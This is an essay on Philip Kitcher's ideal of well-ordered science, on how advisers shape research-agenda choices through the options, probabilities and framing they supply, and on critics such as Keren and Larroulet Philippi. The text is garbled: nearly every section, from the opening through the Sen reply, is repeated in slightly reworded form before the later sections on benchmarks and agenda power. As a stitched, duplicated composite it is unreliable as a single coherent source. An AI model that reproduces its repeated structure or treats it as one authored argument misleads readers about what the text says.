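# The framing power of whoever informs deliberators about possible research directions

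## Kitcher's ideal deliberation and what its advisers do

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed well-ordered science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) as a standard for judging how a society chooses what to research. On his account, research is well ordered when it matches what a group of ideal deliberators would choose. These imagined people together represent every viewpoint in the society, know what science could offer, and take one another's needs seriously. They learn what science could offer from an adviser, which may be a scientist, a funding agency, an expert committee or an AI system. The adviser does not vote, but deliberators can choose only among research directions they have heard of, and they rely on the adviser to estimate each direction's cost and chance of success and to describe its benefits. The adviser's framing power is the influence over the choice that comes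 from supplying this information.

Kitcher complained that philosophers since Bacon and Descartes had asked how inquirers should discover and justify claims, but had said very little about which claims were worth pursuing. Science looks for significant truths, he argued, and what counts as significant depends on what people at a given time and place want to know or do. Scientists therefore have no general measure of significance to maximise on everybody's behalf. He also doubted that anyone could define human well-being objectively and add it up across people. So he began with individuals' preferences and looked for a way to combine them that suits a society with democratic ideals.

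### Why not a vote, and why not the experts

The crudest way to combine preferences is majority rule, which Kitcher calls "vulgar democracy". Under this ideal, a society should pursue a project if and only if a majority would vote for it. No vote has to take place, as long as committees do roughly what the majority would have wanted. Kitcher thinks this is a very bad ideal because people's preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance. He expects a "tyranny of the ignorant" in which voters dismiss questions of great intellectual interest, overrate short-term benefits and push money toward a few hot topics.

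Kitcher also sees problems with leaving the decision to those who know more. He distinguishes internal elitism, where the scientists in a field decide among themselves, from external elitism, where they share the decision with funders. He considers external elitism the norm in many affluent democracies. One defence of it is that funders have to please voters or customers, so their decisions reflect the public's wishes. Kitcher replies that they reflect only untutored wishes, and not even all of those, since a politician loses little by ignoring a small minority scattered across many districts. Funders may also find it more profitable to manipulate what people want than to serve it. Scientists left to themselves tend to favour particular kinds of problem and the instruments and skills they already have.

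The defence of elitism that worried Kitcher most is that informing citizens properly would take impossibly long, while informing them hastily would barely change their views and so result in vulgar democracy again. He had no worked-out institution to propose in reply, and said the sociological data for a realistic model did not exist. His alternative is "enlightened democracy", in which scientific experts tutor the decision-makers and every widespread perspective gets a hearing, and he asked only that nobody dismiss it before it has been tried. He admitted that this defence is thin. It also relies on tutoring for nearly all of the difference between the democracy he wants and the one he rejects.

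### The 2001 procedure

Kitcher introduces his alternative with the example of a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. They tell one another what they would like and how badly, learn about the options, drop whatever somebody would hate, and settle on a plan that an initial vote might well not have produced. The deliberators in his procedure do much the same for research, except that they begin with only a very partial idea of what is possible.

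Each deliberator first learns what potential lines of inquiry could contribute, practically and intellectually. Significance graphs help with this. They are Kitcher's diagrams of how research questions get their importance from other questions and from practical aims. Each deliberator then works out how these inquiries bear on their existing goals, lists outcomes that science might promote, and gives each outcome a number for how intensely they want it. Kitcher calls the result tutored preferences.

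Next the deliberators compare lists. They explain their reasons, listen to the others, and revise again, aiming for a common list that leaves nobody substantially underrepresented. If they all arrive at the same weights, that list is the collective wish list. If they don't, each says which lists he or she could accept as fair. If some lists are acceptable to everyone, the group chooses one of those, voting if there are several. If none are, it votes on all the lists that anyone found acceptable. Kitcher concedes in a footnote that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to any such procedure, though he hopes the bad cases are rare. The theorem shows that no voting rule over three or more options can meet a short set of plausible fairness conditions at once.

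The wish list records what people want but doesn't cover what research can achieve, so the deliberators turn to experts. They find these experts through chains of deference. They pick out the people they defer to on science in general, who defer to a subgroup on a given field, which defers to a smaller subgroup on a subfield, and so on. The group at the end of the chain estimates the probability that a line of inquiry will deliver an outcome on the list.

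An arbitrator then turns the wishes and probabilities into agendas. For each possible budget, the arbitrator considers every way of dividing the money among projects that respects the moral limits on research, which the deliberators settle separately as questions about rights. The arbitrator picks the division with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *w* × *p* over all outcomes, where *w* is an outcome's weight on the wish list and *p* is the probability that the division delivers it. Finally, the deliberators choose among the budgets and their agendas, by majority vote if they cannot agree.

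An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose three lines of research cost the same and the budget pays for one.

| Research line | Weight | Probability of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 60 | 0.30 | 18 |
| Battery | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Dark-matter study | 30 | 0.50 | 15 |

The arbitrator chooses the battery, although the deliberators want the vaccine more and the dark-matter study is more likely to succeed. If there were money for two lines of research, the arbitrator would add the vaccine, bringing the total to 38 points, and the deliberators would have to decide whether the extra 18 points justify twice the spending.

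### Three ways in for an adviser

Every row and nearly every number in that table depends on somebody's advice. The rows are the research directions that reach the deliberators. If nobody had mentioned the battery, the vaccine would have won by 18 to 15, with every remaining figure correct. The probabilities come from the experts, and raising the vaccine's chance from 0.30 to 0.34 would give it 20.4 points and first place. The deliberators set the weights, but these are tutored weights, set after hearing what a vaccine or a battery would do for them. An account vivid enough to raise the vaccine's weight from 60 to 67 would also put it ahead, at 20.1 points. The adviser doesn't break the arbitrator's rule or overrule anyone in any of these cases.

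Kitcher excludes such things from the ideal by stipulation. His experts are disinterested, and anyone whose personal preferences the project would affect may not take part in judging it. He calls it "an obvious possibility" that, in the real world, the people most competent to judge a line of research all have a stake in it. But for his purposes it is enough to imagine experts who know everything the real ones know and stand to gain nothing. Gaillard (2013), in *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate*, extends this difficulty to public debates in general, arguing that the best-informed participants tend to be those with a deep interest in the field, and that they are the least likely to change their minds.

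If the deliberators cannot agree whom to trust, or the experts disagree or can give only a range, the output is a record of what each group said and how much support it has among deliberators who know its track record, instead of a single probability. The arbitrator then looks for the agenda that best fits the majority view among the people most often regarded as experts. Kitcher gives no formula for this, but supposes that the arbitrator judges as a disinterested, intelligent and reasonable person would. The arbitrator therefore relies on judgment instead of calculation where the evidence is weakest, and so becomes an adviser too.

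These precautions leave a gap. Kitcher requires the experts who estimate probabilities and the arbitrator to be disinterested. But his ideal procedure names no teacher for the opening lesson, in which deliberators learn what lines of inquiry exist and why they matter, so it sets no condition on one. The deliberators simply receive complete information, which protects them because a tutor has nothing left to omit or play up when they know everything about every option. A real tutor, even one with no stake in the outcome, still has to leave most things out and put the rest in some order. Gaillard notes that a related problem arises one step earlier, because before citizens can debate a field, somebody has to have decided that it is a field and that it needs debating. Ideally a prior debate would have settled that, but that debate would need its own prior debate, and so on without end. The ideal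 deliberators avoid this regress by weighing all the broad directions of research at once, which no actual panel has done.

Kitcher describes actual research policy, in contrast to his ideal, as a meeting between consumers with a very incomplete grasp of the options and inquirers "strongly motivated to present research projects in ways they think will appeal". His main example is the public case for the Human Genome Project. He also sees that neglect at the start can leave a group permanently choosing among options that exclude the one it wanted. He counts these as departures from well-ordered science, but he does not ask how much of the outcome in any given case is due to the adviser.

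### The 2011 restatement

Ten years later, in *Science in a Democratic Society*, Kitcher changed much of his account of ideal deliberation but kept the advisers' role. According to the reconstruction in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science* (Eigi 2016), experts still tutor a representative group about significance and research possibilities, the group identifies the projects it cares about, and experts estimate the chances of success before anyone sets budgets.

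The most visible change is in who deliberates. In 2001 Kitcher considered a deliberation among all human beings but thought it hopeless, because he could not expect the parties to share democratic ideals. He settled for citizens of the society that pays for the research, who would first learn about the needs of outsiders. The conversation he described in 2011 includes all human beings, even future generations, and requires "mutual engagement", in which participants take one another's preferences as seriously as their own. They must also hold true beliefs about the natural world, the consequences of their choices and what the others want. That last requirement is again a stipulation, and a larger one than before, because people not yet born cannot explain their wishes. In any real approximation, an adviser would have to explain those wishes for them.

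Kitcher also changed his grounds for the ideal. He had earlier taken democratic values for granted, but he now derives the ideal from a general theory of ethics. In that theory, moral rules began as a way for small human bands to repair failures of altruism through discussion among equals, and a value judgment is sound if an ideal version of that discussion would endorse it. Matthew Brown's review of *Science in a Democratic Society* identifies a consequence for research agendas. In Kitcher's 2001 account, scientists could determine what was scientifically significant and hand the result to the deliberators, and moral and political values came in afterwards. In the 2011 account, a problem is significant because the ideal conversation singles it out, and the significance graphs are only a helpful means of communication. In principle this takes some power away from the adviser, who can no longer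 declare what matters before the discussion opens, but in practice the deliberators still learn about the candidate problems from the same people.

The rest of the book extends the standard from choosing research to certifying, distributing and applying the results, and adds some practical proposals. One is an "atlas of scientific significance", a regularly updated survey of what each field has achieved and where it could go, alongside an index of the needs that different social groups find most urgent. Another is to take small representative groups of citizens behind the scenes of research, tutor them, and have them report what they learn to the public. Henry Richardson, who also reviewed the book, notes that Kitcher even considers letting such groups arbitrate some difficult questions of policy. That would give citizens a role that Kitcher had given to an idealised judge in 2001. Their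 tutors and whoever compiles the atlas would also matter more than any adviser in the original scheme, because they would supply the material the citizens use to decide.

Both reviewers think Kitcher has limited trust in the public. Brown reads him as content with elitism as long as elites reach roughly the conclusions of the ideal conversation, whereas John Dewey, whom Kitcher claims to follow, would have wanted real participation even if it led to worse conclusions. Richardson finds him unwilling to let actual citizens specify public ends. Both readings fit the 2001 text, where Kitcher insisted that nobody should stage his deliberation in a whole population, which would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea" given how imperfect and costly real discussions are. He wanted institutions that get the right results, however they do it.

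### Can anyone aim at it?

Most of the critics have asked how a science ministry could use a deliberation that is imaginary. In *Science and the Common Good* (2002), her review of the first book, Helen Longino welcomed the opening of research agendas to democratic argument but asked how privately funded research could ever come under the standard. Later writers count her among those who find it too idealised to help in present circumstances. Kitcher replied in *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002) that well-ordered science is an ideal, not a procedure for working towards it. He said that finding the way there needs a large body of empirical knowledge that he lacked, and he invited social scientists to help supply it. He called the question about private funding somewhat peculiar, because anyone committed to the ideal should want to resist privatisation. Markets respond to the raw preferences of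 the rich, so the world spends more on hair loss and obesity than on a tuberculosis vaccine.

The distinction is sound, and it answers the complaint that nobody could hold the conversation. It doesn't explain why the outcome of an imaginary conversation should bind anyone. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that the usual arguments for democracy don't explain this either. Some people value democracy because taking part improves citizens' characters, but nobody takes part in a hypothetical vote. Others value it because democratic decisions tend to be good ones. A hypothetical procedure could make even better decisions, but we are not very good at predicting what they would be. If we were, Keren adds, we would have a strong case for abolishing real elections, since we could have their benefits without their drawbacks. He thinks arguments from equality also fail, because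 people with an equal say might well agree on principles that assign decisions about research unequally. For instance, they might let people spend their own money on the research they like, or give scientists who devote their lives to questions of pure curiosity more say over those questions.

Two years later, Keren's *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* (2015) took up the strongest analogy in Kitcher's favour, a medical one. Doctors should do what an unconscious patient would have decided, even against the patient's interests, so they should withhold a blood transfusion from a Jehovah's Witness who would have refused it. Perhaps, similarly, when the public cannot follow the science, policy should follow what it would have decided if informed. Keren gives two reasons against this. Respecting the patient's values sacrifices only the patient's interests, whereas following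 an imagined majority sacrifices some people's interests to the values of others. And a majority's verdict need not express the majority's principles. Keren's case for this is abstract, but it can be put in terms of research. Suppose three people vote on whether to fund whatever relieves most suffering, whether malaria research does so, and whether to fund malaria research. The first says yes to all three. The second accepts the principle but denies the fact, and the third accepts the fact but rejects the principle, so both oppose the funding. A majority then accepts the principle and a majority accepts the fact, but a majority opposes the research that follows from them. Whoever chooses whether the group votes on principles or on projects therefore determines the result.

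Keren concludes that an informed hypothetical decision can be evidence about what is best but has no authority beyond that. An adviser who claims to know what the public would want if it understood the issue is therefore making a prediction, which does not give the adviser the public's right to decide. Keren adds that the opposite view has an odd implication. If policy only had to match the hypothetical decision, it would not matter how badly informed or thoroughly manipulated the actual public was.

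Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, criticizes the ideal itself. He accepts Kitcher's distinction between aims and means but adds another, between normative ideals that are answers and those that are procedures. John Rawls's principles of justice are answers. Rawls derived them from an imaginary choice, but we can apply them without returning to that choice. Free and fair elections are a procedure, and the only way to learn their answer is to run some real version of them. Kitcher's agenda is an ideal of the first kind, because he tells us to aim at the deliberators' conclusions and warns against imitating their conversation. Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can find out what those conclusions are.

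His comparison with Rawls shows why. Rawls's deliberators know nothing about their own circumstances, have the same basic wants and choose from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still dispute whether he got their choice right. Kitcher's deliberators bring every perspective on Earth, including those of people yet unborn, and have to produce a complete list of projects with a level of support for each. Kitcher's one prediction is that, tractability aside, they would divide medical research according to how much suffering each disease causes, which he calls the fair-share principle. Larroulet Philippi replies that no such single measure exists for comparing health with education or cosmology. Even within medicine, he says, the deliberators might prefer to favour the worst off, or to ignore tractability on the ground that nobody deserves less research because their disease is harder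 to make progress on. In the invented example, ignoring tractability means removing the column of probabilities, which puts the vaccine first.

Dale Jamieson (2002), in *Science's Social Responsibility*, similarly suspected that Kitcher did not clearly separate his own views on science policy from what his deliberators would decide. Jamieson saw nothing in the procedure to stop the deliberators from dropping particle physics in favour of a war on ageing.

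Larroulet Philippi thinks a real panel could not settle such questions by experiment. A mini-public, a small group of ordinary citizens who study an issue and discuss it, cannot represent every affected interest or acquire a wide understanding of all lines of research, and its members are unlikely to devote themselves to promoting one another's wishes. Keren is more hopeful about such exercises, though only as partial evidence. An informed sample of citizens resembles the public in its interests and scientists in its knowledge, so its verdict can help to show whether a dispute between the public and scientists comes from ignorance or from differing interests.

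Kitcher also replies, in a passage Larroulet Philippi quotes from the 2011 book, that without some idea of the destination, attempts at improvement "will be leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi counters with the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can often recognise an improvement, such as less discrimination against women, without any picture of a perfectly just society. I find Sen's point hard to answer, and Kitcher's own practice supports it.

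## Kitcher's ideal deliberation and what its advisers do

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed well-ordered science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) as a standard for judging how a society chooses what to research. On his account, research is well ordered when it matches what ideal deliberators would choose. These are imagined people who together represent every viewpoint in the society, who know what science could offer, and who take one another's needs seriously. They learn what science could offer from an adviser, which may be a scientist, a funding agency, an expert committee or an AI system. The adviser has no vote, but deliberators can choose only among research directions they have heard of, and they rely on the adviser to estimate each direction's cost and chance of success and to describe its benefits. Framing power is the influence the adviser has over the choice by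 supplying this information.

Kitcher complained that philosophers since Bacon and Descartes had asked how inquirers should discover and justify claims, but had said very little about which claims were worth investigating. He argued that scientists look for significant truths, and that what counts as significant depends on what people at a given time and place want to know or do. So there is no general measure of significance for scientists to maximise on everybody's behalf. He also doubted that anyone could define human well-being objectively and add it up across people. He therefore started from individuals' preferences and looked for a way to combine them that suits a society with democratic ideals.

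### Why not a vote, and why not the experts

The crudest way to combine preferences is majority rule, which Kitcher calls "vulgar democracy". Under this ideal, a society should pursue a project if and only if a majority would vote for it. No actual vote is needed, as long as committees do roughly what the majority would have wanted. Kitcher thinks this is a very bad ideal because people's preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance. He expected a "tyranny of the ignorant" in which voters dismiss questions of great intellectual interest, overrate short-term benefits and direct money toward a few hot topics.

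Leaving the decision to those who know more also has problems. Kitcher distinguishes internal elitism, where the scientists in a field decide among themselves, from external elitism, where they share the decision with funders. He thinks external elitism is normal in many affluent democracies. One defence of it is that funders have to please voters or customers, so the public's wishes still influence the decision. Kitcher replies that only untutored wishes have this influence, and not even all of those, since a politician loses little by ignoring a small minority scattered across many districts. Funders may also find it more profitable to manipulate what people want than to serve it. Scientists left to themselves tend to favour particular kinds of problem and the instruments and skills they already have.

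The defence of elitism that most worried Kitcher is a dilemma. Informing citizens properly would take impossibly long, but informing them hastily would barely change their views, and the result would again be vulgar democracy. Kitcher had no worked-out institution to offer in reply, and said that the sociological data for a realistic model did not exist. He asked only that nobody dismiss "enlightened democracy" before it has been tried. In this system, scientific experts tutor the decision-makers and every widespread perspective gets a hearing. He admitted that this defence is thin. It also means that tutoring accounts for nearly all of the difference between the democracy he wants and the one he rejects.

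### The 2001 procedure

Kitcher introduces his alternative with the example of a family that has a free evening and wants to spend it together. They tell one another what they would like and how strongly, learn about the options, drop any that someone would hate, and settle on a plan that an initial vote might well not have produced. The deliberators in his procedure do much the same for research, except that they begin with only a very partial idea of what is possible.

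Each deliberator first learns what potential lines of inquiry could contribute, practically and intellectually, with the help of significance graphs, Kitcher's diagrams of how research questions get their importance from other questions and from practical aims. Each then works out how these inquiries bear on goals the deliberator already had, and lists outcomes that science might promote, with a number for how intensely the deliberator wants each one. Kitcher calls the result tutored preferences.

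Next the deliberators compare lists. They explain their preferences, listen to one another, and revise their lists again, aiming for a common list that leaves nobody substantially underrepresented. If they all arrive at the same weights, that list is the collective wish list. If they don't, each says which lists he or she could accept as fair. If some lists are acceptable to everyone, the group chooses one of them, voting if there are several. If none is, the group votes on all the lists that anyone found acceptable. In a footnote Kitcher concedes that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is a problem for any procedure of this sort. According to the theorem, no voting rule over three or more options can meet a few plausible fairness conditions at once. Kitcher hopes the bad cases are rare.

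The wish list contains what people want, whether or not research can achieve it. To learn what research can achieve, the deliberators consult experts, whom they find through chains of deference. They pick the people they defer to on science in general, those people defer to a subgroup on a given field, that subgroup defers to a smaller one on the subfield, and so on. The last group estimates the probability that a line of inquiry will deliver an outcome on the list.

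An arbitrator then turns the wishes and probabilities into agendas. For each possible budget, the arbitrator considers every way of dividing the money among projects that respects the moral limits on research, which the deliberators settle separately as questions about rights. The arbitrator picks the division with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *w* × *p* over all outcomes, where *w* is an outcome's weight on the wish list and *p* is the probability that the division delivers it. Finally, the deliberators choose among the budgets and their agendas, by majority vote if they cannot agree.

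An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose three lines of research cost the same and the budget pays for one.

| Research line | Weight | Probability of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 60 | 0.30 | 18 |
| Battery | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Dark-matter study | 30 | 0.50 | 15 |

The battery wins, although the deliberators want the vaccine more and the dark-matter study is more likely to succeed. If there were money for two lines of research, the arbitrator would add the vaccine, bringing the total to 38, and the deliberators would have to decide whether 18 more points justify twice the spending.

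### Three ways in for an adviser

Advisers influence every part of that table. The rows are the research directions that reach the deliberators. If nobody had mentioned the battery, the vaccine would have won by 18 to 15, with every remaining figure correct. The experts supply the probabilities, and the margin is narrow enough that raising the vaccine's chance from 0.30 to 0.34 gives it 20.4 points and first place. The deliberators set the weights, but these are tutored, because people set them after hearing what a vaccine or a battery would do for them. An account vivid enough to raise the vaccine's weight from 60 to 67 also puts it first, with 20.1 points. In each case, the adviser changes the result without breaking the arbitrator's rule or overruling anyone.

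Kitcher stipulates that the experts in his ideal deliberation are disinterested, and that anyone whose personal preferences a project would affect may not take part in judging it. He calls it "an obvious possibility" that, in the real world, the people most competent to judge a line of research all have a stake in it. For his purposes, though, it is enough to imagine experts who know everything the real ones know and stand to gain nothing. Gaillard (2013), in *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate*, finds the same difficulty in public debates generally, where the best-informed participants tend to be those with a deep interest in the field and are unlikely to change their minds.

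Kitcher treats disagreement similarly. If the deliberators cannot agree whom to trust, or the experts disagree or can give only a range, the output is a record of which groups said what, and how much support each group has among deliberators who know its track record, instead of a single probability. The arbitrator then looks for the agenda that best fits the majority view among the people whom deliberators most often consider experts. Kitcher gives no formula for this, but supposes that the arbitrator judges as a disinterested, intelligent and reasonable person would. The arbitrator therefore relies on judgment instead of calculation where the evidence is weakest, and so becomes an adviser too.

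These precautions do not cover the opening lesson, in which deliberators learn what lines of inquiry exist and why they matter. Kitcher requires the arbitrator and the experts who estimate probabilities to be disinterested, but his ideal procedure names no teacher and so imposes no condition on one. He assumes that the deliberators receive complete information. This protects them, because a tutor cannot omit or play up anything when the deliberators know everything about every option. A real tutor, even one with no stake in the outcome, has to leave most things out and put the rest in some order. Gaillard notes a related problem one step earlier. Before citizens can debate a field, somebody has to have decided that it is a field and that it needs debating. Ideally a prior debate would have settled that, but that debate would need another before it, and so on without end. The ideal deliberators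 avoid this regress by weighing all the broad directions of research at once, whereas organised public debates, Gaillard observes, have always kept to one particular field.

In contrast to his ideal, Kitcher describes actual research policy as a meeting between consumers with a very incomplete grasp of the options and inquirers "strongly motivated to present research projects in ways they think will appeal". His main example is the public case for the Human Genome Project. He also recognizes that neglect at the start can leave a group forever choosing among options that exclude the one it wanted. He counts these as departures from well-ordered science, but does not ask how much of the outcome in a given case is due to the adviser.

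### The 2011 restatement

Ten years later, in *Science in a Democratic Society*, Kitcher changed much of his account but kept the advisers' role. According to Eigi's (2016) reconstruction in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, experts still tutor a representative group about significance and research possibilities, the group still identifies the projects it cares about, and experts still estimate chances of success before anyone sets budgets.

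The most visible change is in who deliberates. In 2001 Kitcher considered deliberation among all human beings but thought it hopeless, because he saw no reason to expect them to share democratic ideals. He settled for citizens of the society that pays for the research, who would acquaint themselves with the needs of outsiders. The 2011 conversation includes the whole human species, future generations among them, and requires what he calls mutual engagement: participants take one another's preferences as seriously as their own. They must also hold true beliefs about the natural world, the consequences of their choices and what the others want. That last requirement is again a stipulation, and a bigger one than before, because people not yet born cannot explain their wishes. In any real approximation, an adviser would have to do it for them.

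Kitcher also changed his grounds for the ideal. He had earlier taken democratic values for granted, but now he derives the ideal from a general theory of ethics. On this theory, moral rules began as a way for small human bands to repair failures of altruism through discussion among equals, and a value judgment is sound if an ideal version of that discussion would endorse it. Matthew Brown, in a review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, identifies a consequence for research agendas. In Kitcher's 2001 account, scientists could determine what was scientifically significant and hand the result to the deliberators, and moral and political values came in afterwards. In the 2011 account, a problem is significant because the ideal conversation singles it out, and the significance graphs become just a helpful means of communication. In theory, advisers lose some power because they no longer declare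 what matters before the discussion opens, but the deliberators would still learn about the candidate problems from the same people.

The rest of the book extends the standard from choosing research to certifying, distributing and applying the results. It also proposes an "atlas of scientific significance", a constantly updated survey of what each field has achieved and where it could go, alongside an index of the needs that different social groups find most urgent. Another proposal is to take small representative groups of citizens behind the scenes of research, tutor them, and have them report what they learn to the public. Henry Richardson, who also reviewed the book, notes that Kitcher even considers letting such groups arbitrate some difficult policy questions. That would give citizens a role that Kitcher had given to an idealised judge in 2001. Their decisions would then depend heavily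 on their tutors and on whoever compiles the atlas, since both supply the material the citizens would work from.

Both reviewers question how much room Kitcher leaves for actual participation. Brown reads him as content with elitism so long as elites reach roughly the conclusions of the ideal conversation. In Brown's view, John Dewey, whom Kitcher claims to follow, would have wanted real engagement even if it led to different conclusions. Richardson finds Kitcher unwilling to let actual citizens specify public ends. The 2001 text supports both readings. In it, Kitcher said that staging his deliberation in a whole population would quite probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea" because real discussions are imperfect and costly. He wanted institutions that get the right results by whatever route.

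### Can anyone aim at it?

It is unclear how a science ministry should use an imaginary deliberation. In *Science and the Common Good* (2002), Helen Longino considered the first book an important addition to the literature but asked how privately funded research could ever come under its standard. Later writers count her among those who find the standard too idealised to help in present circumstances. In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) distinguished the ideal, well-ordered science, from a procedure for working towards it. He said that finding such a procedure requires a large body of empirical knowledge that he lacked, and he invited social scientists to help supply it. He called the question about private funding somewhat peculiar, because anyone committed to the ideal should want to resist privatisation. Under market pressure, he wrote, the raw preferences of the rich and powerful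 shape research, so that halting hair loss attracts more investment than a tuberculosis vaccine.

The distinction is sound, and it answers the complaint that nobody could hold the conversation, but it doesn't explain why the outcome of an imaginary conversation should bind anyone. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) argues that the usual arguments for democracy don't explain this either. Some people value democracy because taking part improves citizens' characters, but nobody takes part in a hypothetical vote. Others value it because democratic decisions tend to be good ones. A hypothetical procedure could make even better decisions, but we are not very good at predicting what it would choose. Keren adds that if we were, we would have a powerful argument against holding real votes, since we could have their benefits without their drawbacks. He thinks arguments from equality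 also fail, because people with an equal say might well agree on principles that assign decisions about research unequally. For instance, they might let people spend their own money on the research they like, or give more say on questions of pure curiosity to the scientists who pursue them.

Two years later, Keren's *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* (2015) considered a medical analogy that seems to favour Kitcher. When a patient cannot decide, doctors should do what the patient would have decided, even against the patient's interests. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should withhold it. Perhaps, when the public cannot follow the science, policy should likewise follow what the public would have decided if informed. Keren gives two reasons against this. Respecting the patient's values sacrifices only the patient's interests,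 whereas following an imagined majority sacrifices some people's interests to the values of others. And a majority's verdict need not express the majority's principles. To apply his abstract case to research, suppose that three people vote on whether to fund whatever relieves most suffering, on whether malaria research does so, and on whether to fund malaria research. Ann accepts all three. Ben accepts the principle but denies the fact, so he opposes the funding. Carla accepts the fact but rejects the principle, so she opposes it too. Majorities accept both the principle and the fact, which together support funding malaria research, but a majority also votes against funding it, so whoever chooses whether the group votes on principles or on projects determines the result.

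Keren concludes that the decision the public would make if it were informed can be evidence about what is best, but has no authority beyond that. So an adviser who claims to know what the public would want if it understood the issue is making a prediction, which does not give the adviser the public's right to decide. Keren also notes an odd implication of the opposite view. If policy only had to match the hypothetical decision, it would not matter how ignorant the actual public was or who had misled it.

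Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, accepts Kitcher's distinction between aims and means but criticizes the aim. He points out that some normative ideals are answers. John Rawls, for example, derived his principles of justice from an imaginary choice, but we can apply the principles without returning to that choice. Other ideals are procedures, such as free and fair elections, where the only way to learn the answer is to run some real version of the procedure. Kitcher's ideal agenda has to be an answer, because he tells us to aim at the deliberators' conclusions and warns against imitating their conversation. Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can find out what those conclusions are.

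His comparison with Rawls shows why. Rawls's deliberators know nothing of their own circumstances, share the same basic wants and choose from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still dispute whether he got their choice right. Kitcher's deliberators bring every human perspective, including those of people not yet born, and must produce a complete list of projects with a level of support for each. Kitcher does predict that, tractability aside, they would divide medical research according to how much suffering each disease causes, which he calls the fair-share principle. Larroulet Philippi replies that no single measure of this kind exists for comparing health with education or cosmology, and that even within medicine the deliberators might prefer to favour the worst off, or to disregard tractability on the ground that it is morally arbitrary who gets a less tractable disease. In the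 invented example, disregarding tractability means ignoring the column of probabilities, which puts the vaccine first.

Dale Jamieson had already voiced a similar suspicion in *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002), that Kitcher did not clearly separate his own views on science policy from what his deliberators would decide. Jamieson saw nothing in the procedure to stop them from dropping particle physics for a war on ageing.

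Larroulet Philippi thinks a real panel could not settle such questions by experiment. A mini-public, a small group of ordinary citizens who study an issue and discuss it, can hardly represent every affected interest or gain a broad understanding of all lines of research, and its members are even less likely to devote themselves to promoting one another's wishes. Keren is more hopeful about such exercises, though only as a source of evidence. An informed sample of citizens resembles the public in its interests and scientists in its knowledge, so its verdict can help show whether a dispute between the public and scientists comes from ignorance or something else.

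Kitcher also replies, in a passage Larroulet Philippi quotes from the 2011 book, that without some idea of the destination, attempts at improvement "will be leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi counters with the economist Amartya Sen's argument that we can often recognise an improvement, such as less discrimination against women, without any picture of a perfectly just society. Sen's point is hard to answer, and Kitcher's own practice supports it, since he found fault with existing research agendas in 2001 without first working out the ideal one.

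### No benchmark for the adviser

In the example, an adviser who reports 0.34 for the vaccine when the right figure is 0.30 sends the money to a line of research worth 18 points when it could have gone to one worth 20. We can measure that loss only because the example stipulates the true weights and probabilities. A real research council has the table its advisers gave it, and if Larroulet Philippi is right, there is no ideal table to compare it with. Nobody can then say how far an adviser moved the outcome from what ideal deliberators would have chosen.

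An adviser's influence on the weights is the hardest to check. Comparing what people wanted before and after the advice can't show whether the adviser taught them well or steered them heavily, because Kitcher sets the earlier preferences aside as untutored, and the tutor's job is to change them. A big shift could come from either. Probabilities are easier to check, since funded projects eventually succeed or fail, and over many projects one can see whether the forecasts held up. But a project that an adviser talked the council out of never produces a result. An option list can be compared with other lists, but never with a complete one.

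Advisers can still be compared with each other by assigning them to similar groups. If the groups' choices differ systematically, the advice mattered. The difference does not show which group came closer to the ideal, or even that either went wrong, since Kitcher allows that the arbitrator may end up with several rival agendas and no decisive way to rank them. Agreement between the groups also proves little, because if both advisers leave out the battery, both groups will choose the vaccine.

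One can also check whether the deliberation met Kitcher's conditions without judging its result. An adviser with a stake in the vaccine violates the requirement of disinterest whatever the deliberators choose, and an adviser who reports a single probability when the experts are split violates the requirement to record their disagreement. This check treats Kitcher's ideal as a procedure to imitate, a reading he declined for research agendas, but it gives a critic of a real adviser something to look for. It cannot show how much a violation changed the result. An adviser's stake in the vaccine may have moved the vaccine's score by two points or not at all.

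## Choosing which research options are listed

An adviser with a stake in the vaccine can make it win by leaving the battery off the list, without inflating the vaccine's score. The deliberators still vote freely, and anyone who checks the arbitrator's arithmetic will find it correct. With a budget for one project, they lose 2 points because of the omission. With a budget for two, they lose 5, because they fund the dark-matter study alongside the vaccine instead of the battery. Nobody notices either loss, because the table has no row for the battery.

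Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda power, the ability to affect a decision by controlling what people get to decide on, without casting the deciding vote. It doesn't require bad intentions, because an option is missing from the list whether the adviser hid it or had never heard of it.

Under the arbitrator's rule, an omission matters only if the missing project would have won funding. If the budget pays for only one project, dropping the dark-matter study changes nothing. But Kitcher's deliberators vote whenever they cannot agree, and omitting a losing project can change the result of a vote. Suppose nine of them vote on the three projects and the one with the most votes wins. Four prefer the vaccine, three prefer the battery, and two prefer the dark-matter study, with the battery as their second choice. The vaccine wins with four votes. If the adviser drops the dark-matter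 study, its two supporters switch to the battery, which wins by five to four. So an adviser can also help the vaccine by keeping a third project on the list that has no chance of winning. Other voting rules would handle this case better, but Arrow's theorem implies that any rule meeting his other fairness conditions will sometimes let a losing option affect which of the others wins.

### Issues that never come up

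In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got proposals adopted or blocked. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method overlooks people who keep an issue from ever becoming a proposal. They do this by sustaining values and procedural rules that keep the issue out of public discussion, and when they are most successful, there is no identifiable decision to reveal their influence. Dahl considered one New Haven commission almost powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to.

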